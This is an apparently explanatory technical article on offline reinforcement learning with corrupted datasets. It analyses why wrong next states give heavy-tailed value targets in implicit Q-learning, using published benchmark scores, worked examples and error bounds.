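# Heavy-tailed value targets from corrupted transitions in offline reinforcement learning

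## Offline reinforcement learning and the ways its data can be corrupted

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns to make sequences of decisions. The agent acts in an environment, receives numerical rewards and adjusts its behaviour to collect more of them. In offline reinforcement learning, the agent learns from a fixed dataset that another process collected earlier, such as the logs of a robot or the treatment histories of patients, and does not act during training. Each record in the dataset is a transition (s, a, r, s'), which consists of a state, an action, the reward that followed and the next state.

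Logged data can be wrong because sensors drift, people mislabel things, or an attacker alters records. In *Towards Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning under Diverse Data Corruption* (2023), Yang, Zhong and colleagues corrupted states, actions, rewards and next states in turn and found that wrong next states often did the most damage. They traced much of this damage to heavy tails in the values the algorithm trains on. A wrong next state can make one of these values extreme, and the usual squared loss gives extreme values a lot of weight. The paper appeared at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in 2024, and later work on corrupted data has largely kept its experimental setup.

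### States, policies and values

The standard model of a decision problem is the Markov decision process. The tutorial *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) defines it as a set of states, a set of actions, a distribution over starting states, a reward function, a discount factor γ, and the dynamics, meaning the probability of each next state given the current state and action. A policy π(a|s) gives the probability of choosing each action in each state. The agent seeks a policy with the highest expected return, where the return is the discounted sum of rewards r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + ….

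The discount factor γ sets how far into the future the sum effectively extends. Yang and colleagues use γ = 0.99, so a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% as much as an immediate one. A reward of 1 at every step forever gives a discounted sum of 100, so values can be much larger than any single reward.

Two functions summarise the future under a policy. V(s) is the expected return from state s, and Q(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards. One recursion ties them together:

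Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ · E[V(s')]

Here E averages over the next states the dynamics can produce. The advantage, Q(s, a) − V(s), measures how much better an action is than the policy's usual choice in that state.

### Learning without trying anything out

The goal of offline learning is usually to outperform the recorded behaviour, which is harder than copying it. This requires answering questions about what would have happened after actions that nobody took, which Levine and colleagues call counterfactual queries. An online agent can answer one by trying the action, but an offline agent has only its own estimate.

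Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018) called the resulting failure extrapolation error in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*. A neural network estimates a value for every state and action, including pairs far from anything in the data, and some of these estimates are much too high. An algorithm that picks the action with the highest estimated value tends to select these overestimates. An online agent would take the action, get a lower return than predicted and lower its estimate, but an offline agent can't make this correction because it never tries the action. In one experiment on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, Fujimoto and colleagues trained two agents at the same time, with the same algorithm and on the same transitions. The agents differed only in that one had chosen the actions in the data. The other performed far worse in every trial, and its value estimates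 tended to diverge.

Most offline methods keep the policy close to the recorded actions or lower the estimated values of unfamiliar ones. Both approaches assume that the recorded data is correct.

### The bootstrapped target

Nobody supplies the algorithm with true values to learn from, so it makes its own labels. For each transition it computes the bootstrapped target

r + γV(s')

and trains Q(s, a) to match it. The reward comes from the data, while V(s') is the learner's current estimate of everything after the first step. The gap between the target and the prediction, r + γV(s') − Q(s, a), is the residual, also called the temporal-difference error.

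Each round of this regression moves value back by one step. Suppose a chain has three states, A, B and C, only the step out of C earns a reward, of 1, and all estimates start at zero. After the first round, C has the value 1 and the other two still have 0. After the second, B has 0.99, which is γ times the value of C. After the third, A has 0.9801. Repeated rounds would carry an error back along the chain in the same way.

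With an exact table of values, repeating the update is guaranteed to converge to a single fixed point because, as Levine and colleagues note, the update is a contraction. Each round multiplies the largest error by at most γ. As an illustration, halving the error can take about 69 rounds when γ is 0.99. The convergence guarantee does not cover deep networks. In practice, implementations steady the process by computing targets from a target network, a copy of the learner that lags behind it.

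Fujimoto and colleagues proved, for finite problems, that Q-learning on a fixed batch converges to the optimal values of the decision process that the batch describes. In that process, the probability of each next state is its share of the outcomes recorded for a given state-action pair. If a recorded next state is wrong, the learner therefore converges to the optimal values of a slightly different problem. Such errors matter more with continuous states, because an exact state-action pair seldom occurs twice. One record then supplies the entire outcome distribution for its pair, and only the network's smoothing across similar pairs can dilute a mistake.

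### Implicit Q-learning and its three losses

The main method in the work on corrupted data is implicit Q-learning (IQL), which Kostrikov, Nair and Levine (2021) introduced in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning*. IQL avoids extrapolation error in value learning by never evaluating actions outside the dataset. It uses three losses, each averaged over recorded transitions.

The Q-function learns by squared loss on the bootstrapped target:

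L_Q = E[(r + γV(s') − Q(s, a))²]

The state value learns by expectile regression, a lopsided form of least squares. With u = Q(s, a) − V(s),

L_V = E[w(u) · u²], where w(u) = τ if u ≥ 0 and 1 − τ if u < 0

At τ = 0.5 this gives the mean of the Q-values of the recorded actions. A higher τ penalises errors more when V is below a Q-value than when it is above, so V moves up towards the Q-values of the better actions. If a state has two equally common actions with Q-values of 0 and 10, the mean is 5, the 0.7 expectile is 7 and the 0.9 expectile is 9. As τ approaches 1, V approaches the value of the best action in the data. Yang and colleagues use 0.7.

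The policy learns by advantage-weighted imitation:

L_π = −E[exp(β(Q(s, a) − V(s))) · log π(a|s)]

The minus sign, which *Test-time Offline Reinforcement Learning on Goal-related Experience* (2025) includes and Kostrikov and colleagues leave out, makes this a loss to minimise. The loss trains the policy to copy recorded actions, with more weight on those with higher advantages. For illustration, with β = 3, the setting in Yang and colleagues' experiments, an action with an advantage of 0.5 gets about 4.5 times the weight of one with zero advantage, and an action with an advantage of −0.5 gets about a fifth. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) concludes more generally that offline learning can improve on its data without explicitly maximising over actions the data do not support.

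Kostrikov and colleagues keep V separate instead of applying the expectile directly to the targets r + γQ(s', a'), because a high target may reflect a lucky jump to a good state rather than the value of the action. Their Q loss is an ordinary squared loss, which fits the mean of the targets, so good and bad luck average out. This works well for genuine randomness in the environment. When the next state is corrupted, however, averaging is the only protection the loss offers, and a mean is sensitive to extreme values. Robust IQL (RIQL), the modified version that Yang and colleagues propose, replaces this squared loss with the Huber loss, which grows only linearly once a residual is large.

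The implementation of IQL also includes clipped double Q-learning, which trains two Q-functions and uses the smaller of their values when updating V and the policy.

All three losses use s and a, but only the Q loss uses r and s', both in its target. A wrong action can therefore mislead the policy directly, because the policy learns to imitate it, while a wrong next state can affect the policy only through the learned values.

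### Four kinds of corruption

Yang and colleagues control the corruption rate, which is the fraction of transitions they alter, and the corruption scale ε, which is the size of the alteration. Their main experiments use a rate of 0.3 and a scale of 1. Random corruption of states, actions and next states adds noise to each dimension separately, drawn uniformly between −ε and +ε standard deviations of that dimension across the dataset. Random corruption of rewards replaces the recorded reward with a new random number.

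| Corruption | Entry altered | Random version at scale 1 | IQL losses that read the entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| State (observation) | s | noise of up to one standard deviation per dimension | Q, V and policy |
| Action | a | noise of up to one standard deviation per dimension | Q, V and policy |
| Reward | r | replacement by a uniform draw from [−30, 30] | Q |
| Dynamics (next state) | s' | noise of up to one standard deviation per dimension | Q |

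The noise shifts each dimension of a state by at most one standard deviation, and by half that on average. But the noise is independent across dimensions, so an altered state may combine joint angles and speeds that never occur together in the simulator.

The range for rewards is wide because, as Yang and colleagues explain, offline algorithms tend to tolerate small random errors in rewards. The expert returns listed in *Regularized Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Hybrid Bayesian Belief* (2026) show how wide it is. They are about 3,234 for Hopper, 4,592 for the two-legged Walker2d and 12,135 for the running HalfCheetah, all simulated robots. If an expert episode lasts the full 1,000 steps, the average reward per step is roughly 3, 5 and 12, so a corrupted reward can be more than nine times an expert's typical reward on Hopper, but only about two and a half times on HalfCheetah.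 Reward corruption and next-state corruption have no common unit, so any ranking of the two holds only for these particular scales.

The corruption can also be adversarial. For states, actions and next states, the attack uses value functions trained beforehand on clean data to find the change, within the same limits, that most lowers the estimated value. For rewards, it multiplies the recorded reward by −ε, which simply flips the sign when ε = 1.

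Papers from 2025 still use this protocol. *Robust Policy Expansion for Offline-to-Online RL under Diverse Data Corruption* (2025) repeats the definitions of random corruption almost word for word, and *Enhancing Robustness of Offline Reinforcement Learning Under Data Corruption via Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (Xu and Chen, 2025) uses IQL and RIQL as the baselines to improve on, under both random and adversarial corruption.

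### Two copies of the same state

In an unbroken recording, the next state of one step is the current state of the following step. A dataset of separate transitions stores that state twice, once as s' and once as s. Yang and colleagues corrupt the two copies independently, so a transition can have a wrong s' while the following transition still has the correct state. This mismatch can't occur if the dataset stores each state only once.

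Xu, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Tackling Data Corruption in Offline Reinforcement Learning via Sequence Modeling*, store whole trajectories rather than separate transitions. Each next state is therefore also the state of the following step, and only states, actions and rewards can be corrupted independently. This changes what a given corruption rate means. For example, if 30% of the states in a long trajectory are wrong, independently of one another, only 49% of the transitions cut from it have both a clean s and a clean s'. It also changes what V learns, because V trains on the corrupted states in a trajectory but generally has to extrapolate to an s' that was corrupted independently.

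Yang and colleagues give several reasons for corrupting each entry separately. Doing so shows how vulnerable each entry is individually, and it matches how theorists model contaminated data. Data can also be corrupted in storage, in transmission or in memory, after software has split the log into four-part records. This last reason holds for tampering and for faults late in the pipeline, but not for a faulty sensor, which would normally corrupt both copies of an observation. Yang and colleagues leave that case to future work. Results on dynamics corruption, as they define it, therefore apply most directly to tampering and late faults.

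### Keeping score

The corruption affects only training. Yang and colleagues test each finished policy in the clean simulator and average the results over four random seeds. They mainly use "medium-replay" datasets from the benchmark collection D4RL (Fu, Nachum and colleagues, 2020). These contain everything an agent experienced while it trained from scratch to a middling level of skill, so they mix clumsy early attempts with fairly competent later ones.

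Raw returns differ greatly between robots, so Fu and colleagues rescale them into a normalised score:

100 × (return − random return) / (expert return − random return)

A policy that acts at random scores 0. For these robots, an agent trained online with soft actor-critic, a standard algorithm, scores 100. Scores can fall below 0 or rise above 100. One point corresponds to roughly 33 units of raw return on Hopper, where the random return is about −20, and to about 124 units on HalfCheetah.

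### Heavy tails and kurtosis

A distribution has a heavy tail when values far from its centre are much more common than under a normal distribution, where only about one value in 16,000 lies more than four standard deviations from the mean. In a heavy-tailed sample, a few extreme values can dominate any quantity that depends on squared values.

The usual summary is kurtosis, the mean fourth power of the deviations from the mean, divided by the square of the variance. For N values Xᵢ with mean X̄,

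κ = [(1/N) Σ(Xᵢ − X̄)⁴] / [(1/N) Σ(Xᵢ − X̄)²]²

Kurtosis equals 3 for a normal distribution. Adding a constant to all the values, or multiplying them all by a nonzero constant, leaves it unchanged, so it measures a distribution's shape regardless of its location or scale. Rare extreme values can raise it sharply. If values are +1 or −1 with equal probability, the kurtosis is 1. If one value in a hundred is instead +10 or −10, again with equal probability, it rises to about 25.5.

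Yang and colleagues use kurtosis to compare the bootstrapped targets from clean and corrupted datasets, but the formula in their paper contains an error. It applies the denominator's outer square to each term instead of to the whole sum. The fourth powers then cancel, and the formula gives N for any data, or 2,048 for each of their samples. The kurtosis values they report differ between datasets, so the mistake is evidently in the printed formula and not in the calculation.

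## Which kind of corruption does the most damage

In Yang and colleagues' main experiments, corrupted next states harmed IQL more, on average, than corrupted states, actions or rewards. This ordering depends on the robot, the quality of the data and the algorithm, and in several settings corrupted states do more harm than corrupted next states.

### Six algorithms on the same corrupted data

Yang and colleagues trained six algorithms without added defences on corrupted medium-replay data. The simplest, behaviour cloning (BC), copies the recorded actions and learns no values. Conservative Q-learning (CQL) learns values but pushes them down for actions outside the data. EDAC and MSG each train an ensemble of Q-functions and lower their value estimates where the ensemble disagrees. Sparse Q-learning (SQL) and IQL learn values from recorded actions only. The researchers trained each algorithm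 for three million steps at the main corruption rate of 0.3 and scale of 1, and averaged its score for each seed over ten episodes.

Each cell in the table gives two normalised scores, the first for random corruption and the second for adversarial corruption. Each score is the average of the published scores for the HalfCheetah, Walker2d and Hopper robots.

| Algorithm | Wrong states | Wrong actions | Wrong rewards | Wrong next states |
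|---|---|---|---|---|
| BC | 21.5 / 22.9 | 25.7 / 11.6 | 23.8 / 23.8 | 23.8 / 23.8 |
| EDAC | 1.0 / 12.4 | 77.1 / 33.4 | 15.2 / 39.6 | 0.7 / 1.2 |
| MSG | 2.1 / 6.7 | 38.3 / 21.9 | 20.3 / 26.6 | 7.2 / −0.3 |
| CQL | 23.7 / 48.3 | 50.8 / 19.0 | 57.6 / 38.3 | 9.9 / 1.0 |
| SQL | 3.3 / 6.1 | 64.1 / 31.3 | 42.6 / 59.6 | 25.0 / 10.7 |
| IQL | 33.5 / 34.4 | 63.3 / 31.0 | 59.1 / 57.8 | 18.6 / 9.3 |

An algorithm's clean score is the same whichever entry is corrupted, so the lowest score in its row marks the largest loss. IQL loses the most when next states are corrupted, whether the corruption is random or adversarial. Under random corruption, it averages about 19 with corrupted next states, 34 with corrupted states, 59 with corrupted rewards and 63 with corrupted actions. Under adversarial corruption, it averages about 9 for next states, 31 for actions, 34 for states and 58 for rewards.

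The same pattern holds only partly for the other value-based methods. Under adversarial corruption, wrong next states are the worst case for EDAC, MSG and CQL as well, but SQL loses slightly more from wrong states. Under random corruption, wrong next states are clearly the worst case for CQL, but MSG and SQL lose more from wrong states, and EDAC scores about zero with either. All five methods do better with wrong rewards than with wrong next states, although the margin varies widely.

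BC ignores rewards and next states, so its scores in those two columns are the same as its clean scores. This makes BC a useful baseline for IQL, whose policy also imitates recorded actions but weights them by learned advantages. If those weights were uninformative, IQL would perform roughly as well as BC. With randomly corrupted next states, IQL averages 18.6 and BC 23.8, so on this measure learning values did worse than plain imitation.

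IQL still holds up better overall than the other four value-based methods. Averaged over all the random corruptions, it loses 31% of its clean performance, while the others lose between 42% and 69%. Yang and colleagues traced this to IQL's policy learning, which imitates actions in the dataset. In a test on Hopper and Walker2d with all four entries corrupted, they kept IQL's value learning but trained the policy to maximise the Q-function directly. The score fell almost to zero, well below BC. Imitation limits the effect of bad value estimates because it keeps the policy close to the actions in the dataset.

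### How much depends on Hopper

The averages hide large differences between the robots. These are IQL's scores for each robot, again with random corruption first and adversarial corruption second, alongside BC's clean score for comparison.

| Robot | Wrong states | Wrong actions | Wrong rewards | Wrong next states | BC, clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 21.4 / 32.6 | 42.2 / 27.5 | 42.3 / 42.6 | 36.7 / 26.7 | 35.8 |
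| Walker2d | 27.2 / 37.7 | 71.3 / 27.5 | 65.3 / 73.5 | 17.7 / −0.1 | 16.0 |
| Hopper | 52.0 / 32.8 | 76.3 / 37.9 | 69.7 / 57.3 | 1.3 / 1.3 | 19.5 |

On Hopper, randomly corrupted next states reduce IQL's score to 1.3, barely better than acting at random. On HalfCheetah they reduce it only to 36.7, and corrupted states do far more damage. Without Hopper, IQL's average score under random corruption would be 24.3 for corrupted states and 27.2 for corrupted next states, reversing which does more damage. The adversarial result depends less on Hopper, because IQL's score also collapses on Walker2d.

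Comparing IQL with BC helps explain this spread. On HalfCheetah and Walker2d, IQL with randomly corrupted next states scores about the same as BC, as if the learned values had become useless but not harmful. The loss on HalfCheetah is small because BC already scores 35.8 and IQL reaches only about 42 when the rewards or actions are corrupted instead. On Hopper, IQL falls far below BC, so the learned values must be steering the policy towards bad actions.

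One possible reason is that Hopper can fall over, which ends the episode. Walker2d episodes also end if the robot falls, while HalfCheetah always runs to the time limit. Going by the dataset sizes that Xu and colleagues list, recorded episodes average 1,000 steps on HalfCheetah, about 276 on Walker2d and about 197 on Hopper. A small difference in posture may therefore determine whether Hopper has many steps left or almost none, so a wrong next state could greatly change the estimated value. This explanation fits the scores, but the experiments were not designed to test it.

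Some of the smaller differences may be chance. When Yang and colleagues doubled the random noise on Walker2d and Hopper, IQL's Hopper score with wrong states rose from 52.0 to 69.7, though more noise is unlikely to have helped. The standard deviation across the four seeds was 16.6 before the doubling and 7.0 after, so gaps of 10 or 15 points on Hopper deserve little weight. The collapse under wrong next states is much less likely to be chance, since IQL scored 1.3 with a standard deviation of 0.5, and 0.9 when the noise was doubled.

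### Better data and a different task

Yang and colleagues repeated the random corruptions on D4RL's medium-expert datasets, which are half expert demonstrations and half demonstrations of middling quality. IQL averages 55.1 with wrong states, compared with 83.5 with wrong next states, 93.0 with wrong actions and 94.2 with wrong rewards. Its Hopper score with wrong next states is 69.7, up from 1.3 in the earlier experiments. Wrong states also give the lowest average score for each of the other four value-based methods. The gap is especially large for SQL, which scores 16.4 with wrong states and 82.5 with wrong next states.

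Better demonstrations probably make accurate values less important. BC averages about 70 on clean medium-expert data, compared with about 24 on medium-replay data, where a learner has to pick out the good actions from many poor ones. If the values fail on medium-expert data, imitation still produces a fairly good policy.

That argument does not explain why wrong states are so harmful. BC scores about 70 with or without random noise in the states, but IQL drops to 55 when the noise is added. The damage to IQL therefore can't come only from imitating actions in the wrong states. Some of it presumably comes from errors in the values, which also take the state as an input, and in the advantage weights calculated from them.

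The ordering changes again on AntMaze, where a simulated four-legged robot must find its way through a maze and is rewarded only for reaching the goal. Yang and colleagues tested four AntMaze datasets with a corruption rate of 0.2. Averaged over the four, IQL scores about 5 with corrupted states, 6 with corrupted rewards, 18 with corrupted next states and 49 with corrupted actions. CQL scores 0 with corrupted rewards and about 17 with corrupted next states.

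The sizes of the corruptions also changed in the mazes, so these figures do not show that next states matter less there. Yang and colleagues had found that algorithms on AntMaze were especially sensitive to noise in states and next states, so they cut the corruption scale for both to 0.3, while keeping the action scale at 1 and the reward scale at 30. A corrupted reward can therefore be as large as 30, whereas reaching the goal of a maze earns a single reward of 1. The average also combines mazes with different results. In the two medium mazes, IQL scores about 34 with corrupted next states and 10 with corrupted rewards, while in the two large ones it scores about 2 or less with either.

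### Whether the scales are comparable

The fairest comparison is between states and next states, because both receive the same noise, in the same units and number of dimensions, and differ only in which copy of the state is wrong. Which one does more damage depends on the algorithm and the dataset. On medium-replay data, corrupting next states does more damage to IQL and CQL, and corrupting states does more damage to MSG and SQL under random corruption. On medium-expert data and AntMaze, corrupting states does more damage to IQL.

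Actions are harder to compare because, although their noise is also measured in standard deviations, an action has fewer dimensions than a state. In Hopper, for example, a state has 11 dimensions and an action has 3, so noise at scale 1 moves a state by about 1.9 standard deviations overall (the root-mean-square distance across all dimensions) but an action by only 1.0.

Rewards are the hardest to compare with other kinds of corruption, because Yang and colleagues enlarged the reward noise thirtyfold so that it would do damage. Corrupted next states still harmed IQL more on medium-replay data. The larger reward noise makes that result more striking, but the comparison between the two corruptions is still unequal.

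Reward and next-state corruption can be compared by how much each changes the bootstrapped target, r + γV(s'). Suppose an expert Hopper policy earns 3 per step and could continue indefinitely. With γ = 0.99, its value is about 300. Redrawing the reward from between −30 and 30 changes the target by at most 33, whereas corrupting the next state could change it by nearly 300 if the value function assigns the corrupted state a value near zero, as it would after a fall. Noise of one standard deviation in the next state can therefore cause a much larger error in the target than the enlarged reward noise. Next-state corruption may do more damage because of these larger errors, even if algorithms are no more sensitive to next-state errors than to reward errors that change the target by the same amount.

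### Why wrong rewards often do little harm

The observation that small reward errors do little damage has a precedent. In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) replaced every reward in a dataset, not just 30% of them, with zero, a random value between 0 and 1, or the true reward with its sign flipped. With these rewards, an offline algorithm called ATAC often learned much better policies than BC on Hopper, and in some cases it outperformed ATAC trained on the true rewards. They found similar effects with several other algorithms, including IQL and CQL, on dozens of datasets.

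Their explanation depends on both the algorithms and the data. Offline algorithms are usually pessimistic, meaning that they assign low values to actions that might lead outside the recorded data. A sufficiently pessimistic agent therefore tries to stay among familiar states over the long run, whatever the rewards are, which is the "survival instinct" of the title. Li and colleagues prove that such an agent approximately maximises the wrong reward while never leaving the data. If most of the policies that stay within the data are good, the wrong reward hardly matters.

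Common datasets often have this second property. In Li and colleagues' example of a small grid world, the agent should reach a key and avoid lava. Recording stops early when the agent touches the lava, but an agent that reaches the key can stay there forever, so the longest trajectories are the successful ones. A pessimistic learner treats a trajectory that stops early as having the lowest possible return, so it heads for the key under all three wrong rewards. BC fails because it copies good and bad trajectories alike. Hopper data has a similar bias, because an agent must avoid falling over to stay within the data for a long time.

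This tolerance depends on the data. Li and colleagues note that broader coverage can make an algorithm more sensitive to wrong rewards, because staying within the data then rules out fewer bad policies. Their theory also assumes that the recorded next states are correct. To stay among familiar states, a learner needs accurate information about where each action leads. Next-state corruption damages that information, so we should not expect the same tolerance of wrong next states.

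Averaging may also protect against the reward corruptions that Yang and colleagues used. In a large group of similar transitions with true reward r, replacing 30% of the rewards with random draws centred on zero gives an average recorded reward of 0.7r. Flipping the signs of 30% instead gives 0.7r − 0.3r = 0.4r. Multiplying every reward by the same positive number doesn't change the ranking of policies, so a learner that averages well can still find the best one. This may be why the adversarial attack on rewards, which at scale 1 only flips signs, hurts IQL no more than random replacement does.

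At scale 2 the attack also doubles the flipped rewards, so the average falls to 0.7r − 0.6r = 0.1r, which leaves almost none of the true signal. IQL's average score on Walker2d and Hopper drops accordingly, from 65.4 at scale 1 to 23.8 at scale 2. With corrupted next states the score is close to zero at both scales. Corrupting next states therefore still does the most damage, but how much worse it is than corrupting rewards depends heavily on the scale.

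### Evidence from later papers

*Robust Policy Expansion for Offline-to-Online RL under Diverse Data Corruption* (2025) repeats the original ordering. Citing Yang and colleagues, it describes IQL as notably robust to corrupted states, actions and rewards but vulnerable to corrupted next states. This description fits Hopper under random corruption, the example at the front of Yang and colleagues' paper. It fits the three-robot average less well, since IQL's score with corrupted states is only about half its score with corrupted actions.

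In other recent work, Xu and Chen treat wrong states and mixtures of corruptions as the hard cases, though their mixtures leave out next states. Their results for unmodified IQL, from three seeds, support part of the earlier findings. With randomly corrupted states, IQL averages 34.7 over the three robots, close to the 33.5 that Yang and colleagues found. When actions and rewards are corrupted as well, the average is 34.2, so random errors in those two entries seem to add little to the damage from wrong states. Under adversarial corruption, the mixture is much worse than wrong states alone, at 13.8 against 31.1.

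*ADG* (2025), which repairs corrupted datasets with a diffusion model, corrupts either the states alone or the states, actions and rewards together. *Drift Q-Learning* (Houssaini, Danesh and colleagues, 2026) replaces 20% to 40% of the actions with random ones during data collection. The robot presumably carries out those actions. If so, the recorded next states are correct, and the test measures tolerance of poor behaviour, not of false records. Neither design can show whether wrong next states do the most damage.

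Xu and colleagues can't isolate next states either, because they store each state only once, but their results help check the rest of the ordering. On the full medium-replay datasets with random corruption, their CQL averages 30.6 with wrong states, 25.2 with wrong actions and 37.2 with wrong rewards. Wrong actions lower the score most here, whereas CQL performed fairly well with them in the earlier experiments. On Walker2d with wrong actions, CQL scores 1.8 in the later paper and 62.7 in the earlier one, although the dataset and the type, rate and scale of corruption are the same.

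Results for the Decision Transformer, which predicts actions from a sequence of past states, actions and desired returns, show a similar discrepancy. It doesn't use bootstrapped targets, so it would be a natural test of whether those targets cause the damage. Yang and colleagues found that wrong actions hurt it most under random corruption, with an average score of 20.7, against 51.1 for wrong states and 60.9 for wrong rewards. Xu and colleagues found that wrong states hurt it most, with an average score of 42.1, against about 52 for both wrong actions and wrong rewards.

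Differences in training may explain some of this. Xu and colleagues trained CQL for one million steps instead of three million, and they suggest that short training also explains why their RIQL scores on the full datasets differ from the original scores. They also chose their own settings for the Decision Transformer. The ordering of corruptions can therefore change even between two papers that share several authors and most of a protocol. The evidence that corrupting next states does the most damage to undefended IQL comes mainly from one set of experiments. It is strongest for Hopper and, under adversarial corruption, Walker2d.

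## How a wrong next state becomes a wrong value target

If a transition contains a wrong next state, written ŝ', IQL computes the bootstrapped target r + γV(s') with V evaluated at ŝ' instead. The target is then off by

γ[V(ŝ') − V(s')]

Suppose a Hopper transition has a reward of 3, and V is 250 at the true next state but 100 at the recorded one. The correct target is 250.5, but the learner computes 102. To cause the same error, a corrupted reward would have to be about −145, far below −30, the lowest value Yang and colleagues draw.

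### The error from each kind of corruption

In this table, a hat marks the altered entry. The last column assumes a deterministic environment and values that were correct before the learner used the altered record.

| Entry altered | Target | Value it trains | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next state | r + γV(ŝ') | Q(s, a) | γ[V(ŝ') − V(s')] |
| Reward | r̂ + γV(s') | Q(s, a) | r̂ − r |
| Action | r + γV(s') | Q(s, â) | Q(s, a) − Q(s, â) |
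| State | r + γV(s') | Q(ŝ, a) | Q(s, a) − Q(ŝ, a) |

A wrong reward adds its own error to the target once. A wrong action or state leaves the target correct but pairs it with the wrong input. With a wrong action, Q(s, â) learns the value of the action the robot took. This error is often small, because the robot can usually make up for one slightly different action over the following steps. With a wrong state, Q(ŝ, a) learns the value of a state the robot wasn't in. That error can be as large as the one from a wrong next state, since the noise has the same size. This may be why corrupted states sometimes did as much damage as corrupted next states.

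When the state s in a transition is corrupted, the dataset also loses the record that would have trained V at the true s. The preceding transition still has the true s as its next state, so its target now depends on an estimate of V(s) that the network generalizes from similar states.

Random noise in the next state is as likely to push the state one way as the other. If V were linear across the range of the noise, the errors would cancel on average, and the targets would have higher variance but the correct mean. The errors do not cancel where V is curved. When the state is close to a fall, for example, a shift one way loses most of the future reward, while a shift the other way gains little.

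Errors from the adversarial attack don't cancel in this way, because the attack searches for next states with low estimated values. If IQL's values broadly agree with the ones used in the attack, most of the errors make the value targets too low, and averaging can't remove them. Consistent with this, IQL scored about half as high under adversarial next-state corruption as under random corruption.

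### Values at states that never occurred

IQL's V loss trains V only at the recorded states s. In uncorrupted data, these include nearly all the next states. But an independently corrupted next state ŝ' appears nowhere else in the dataset, so the V loss has no term that trains V at ŝ', and V(ŝ') depends entirely on how the network generalises from other states.

Kostrikov and colleagues removed unfamiliar actions from the target to avoid the extrapolation error that Fujimoto and colleagues described. The target then relies on V(s'), which is reliable as long as s' resembles the recorded states. Next-state corruption breaks that condition, so the value function has to extrapolate to an unfamiliar state rather than an unfamiliar action.

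The damage depends on a mismatch between the two copies of the state, one stored as the next state of a transition and the other as the starting state of the following transition. If both copies contained the same wrong state ŝ', as in the trajectories that Xu and colleagues store, the following transition would train Q at ŝ' on what really happened next, and V(ŝ') would move towards the value of the true state. A network that fitted these records closely would give ŝ' roughly the right value, so the error in the preceding target would nearly vanish.

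How wrong V(ŝ') can be depends partly on the network. Yang and colleagues use networks with two hidden layers of 256 ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Such a network is piecewise linear. *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (2020) proves that the predictions of two-layer ReLU networks quickly become linear along any direction from the origin once they leave the range of the training data. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) points out that the outermost linear pieces are unbounded. The prediction can therefore rise or fall without limit, so V can exceed any value the rewards could produce.

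This theorem applies best to points far from the data, and many corrupted next states are not that far away. Noise of at most one standard deviation often leaves each coordinate within its recorded range. The corrupted state is then an impossible combination of ordinary joint angles and speeds, and the training data constrain V there only loosely. V could have a large error at such a point, but the theorem doesn't predict one.

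### From state noise to value error

A Lipschitz bound relates the size of the noise to the size of the value error. A function is Lipschitz with constant L if its value never changes by more than L per unit of distance. For V, this means

|V(ŝ') − V(s')| ≤ L · ‖ŝ' − s'‖

The error in the target is then at most γL times the distance between the two states. If we measure each of the n dimensions in its own standard deviations, noise of scale ε moves a state by at most ε√n, so the target error is at most γLε√n. Hopper has 11 dimensions, so at ε = 1 the distance is at most 3.3 and typically about 1.9. For V to fall by 150 over the typical distance, as in the opening illustration, its slope must be about 78 per standard deviation, which is steep but possible for a function that ranges from 0 to about 300.

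The correct value function can itself be very steep. *Residuals-based Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) derives a Lipschitz constant for the optimal values of

L = L_c / (1 − γL_p)

Here L_c limits how fast the immediate reward or cost changes with the state, and L_p limits how fast the dynamics move neighbouring states apart. The formula adds up the resulting differences over time. Two states one unit apart can differ by up to L_c in their first reward. Their successors are at most L_p apart and can add up to another γL_pL_c, and so on.

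With γ = 0.99, dynamics that pull states together by 10% per step (L_p = 0.9) give a constant of about 9 times L_c. The constant is 100 times L_c if the dynamics preserve distances, and 10,000 times L_c if they spread states apart by 1% per step. With slightly more spreading, the series diverges and gives no bound. A legged robot close to falling is such a system, because a small difference in posture quickly becomes a large one.

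The learner uses its own V, however, and nothing in IQL's losses limits how steep that function becomes. Theorists usually assume a limit. Qiao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Dual-Robust Cross-Domain Offline Reinforcement Learning Against Dynamics Shifts*, do so for a method that learns partly from a simulator with the wrong dynamics. For each next state from that simulator, the method uses the lowest value within a distance d. If the learned Q-function has a Lipschitz constant K in the state, and the true next states also lie within d, the learned values are too low by at most

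2γKd / (1 − γ)

The state with the lowest value may be up to 2d from the true next state, so the one-step error can be up to 2γKd. Repeating that error at every future step multiplies it by 1/(1 − γ), or 100 when γ = 0.99. *Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2018) proves a related bound on the value error caused by an inaccurate dynamics model. The bound requires a Lipschitz reward function but does not require bounded rewards.

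### How errors accumulate

Bounded rewards allow a simpler calculation that does not depend on the slope of V. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and R, so values lie between 0 and R/(1 − γ). Suppose also that, for every state-action pair, an attacker replaces a fraction c of the recorded rewards or next states with others from the normal range.

Replacing rewards changes the average reward of a pair by at most cR. Replacing next states changes the average value of the next state by at most cR/(1 − γ), and therefore changes the average target by at most γcR/(1 − γ). Call this one-step error b. The values used in the targets are also wrong, by at most the overall error E, and discounting reduces that contribution to γE. So E ≤ b + γE, which gives E ≤ b/(1 − γ). The two bounds are

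- wrong rewards: E ≤ cR / (1 − γ)
- wrong next states: E ≤ γcR / (1 − γ)²

If R = 1, γ = 0.99 and c = 0.001 (one wrong record in a thousand), the value error is at most 0.1 when rewards are corrupted and at most 9.9 when next states are corrupted. The highest possible value is 100.

Both kinds of error spread backwards through earlier states, which contributes one factor of 1/(1 − γ) to each bound. The bound for next-state errors has a second factor because of the size of V, which already contains about 100 steps of future reward. One wrong next state can therefore misstate about 100 steps of reward, compared with a single step for a wrong reward within the normal range. Maity and Mitra (2026), in *Robust Asynchronous Q-Learning under Reward and State Corruption via Batching*, prove an error bound with the same powers of 1/(1 − γ) for a robust form of Q-learning.

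The 99-to-1 ratio does not apply to Yang and colleagues' experiments, because their corrupted rewards fall outside the normal range. In the earlier example of an expert Hopper policy, the largest possible errors were about 300 from a corrupted next state and 33 from a corrupted reward, a ratio of only about 9 to 1.

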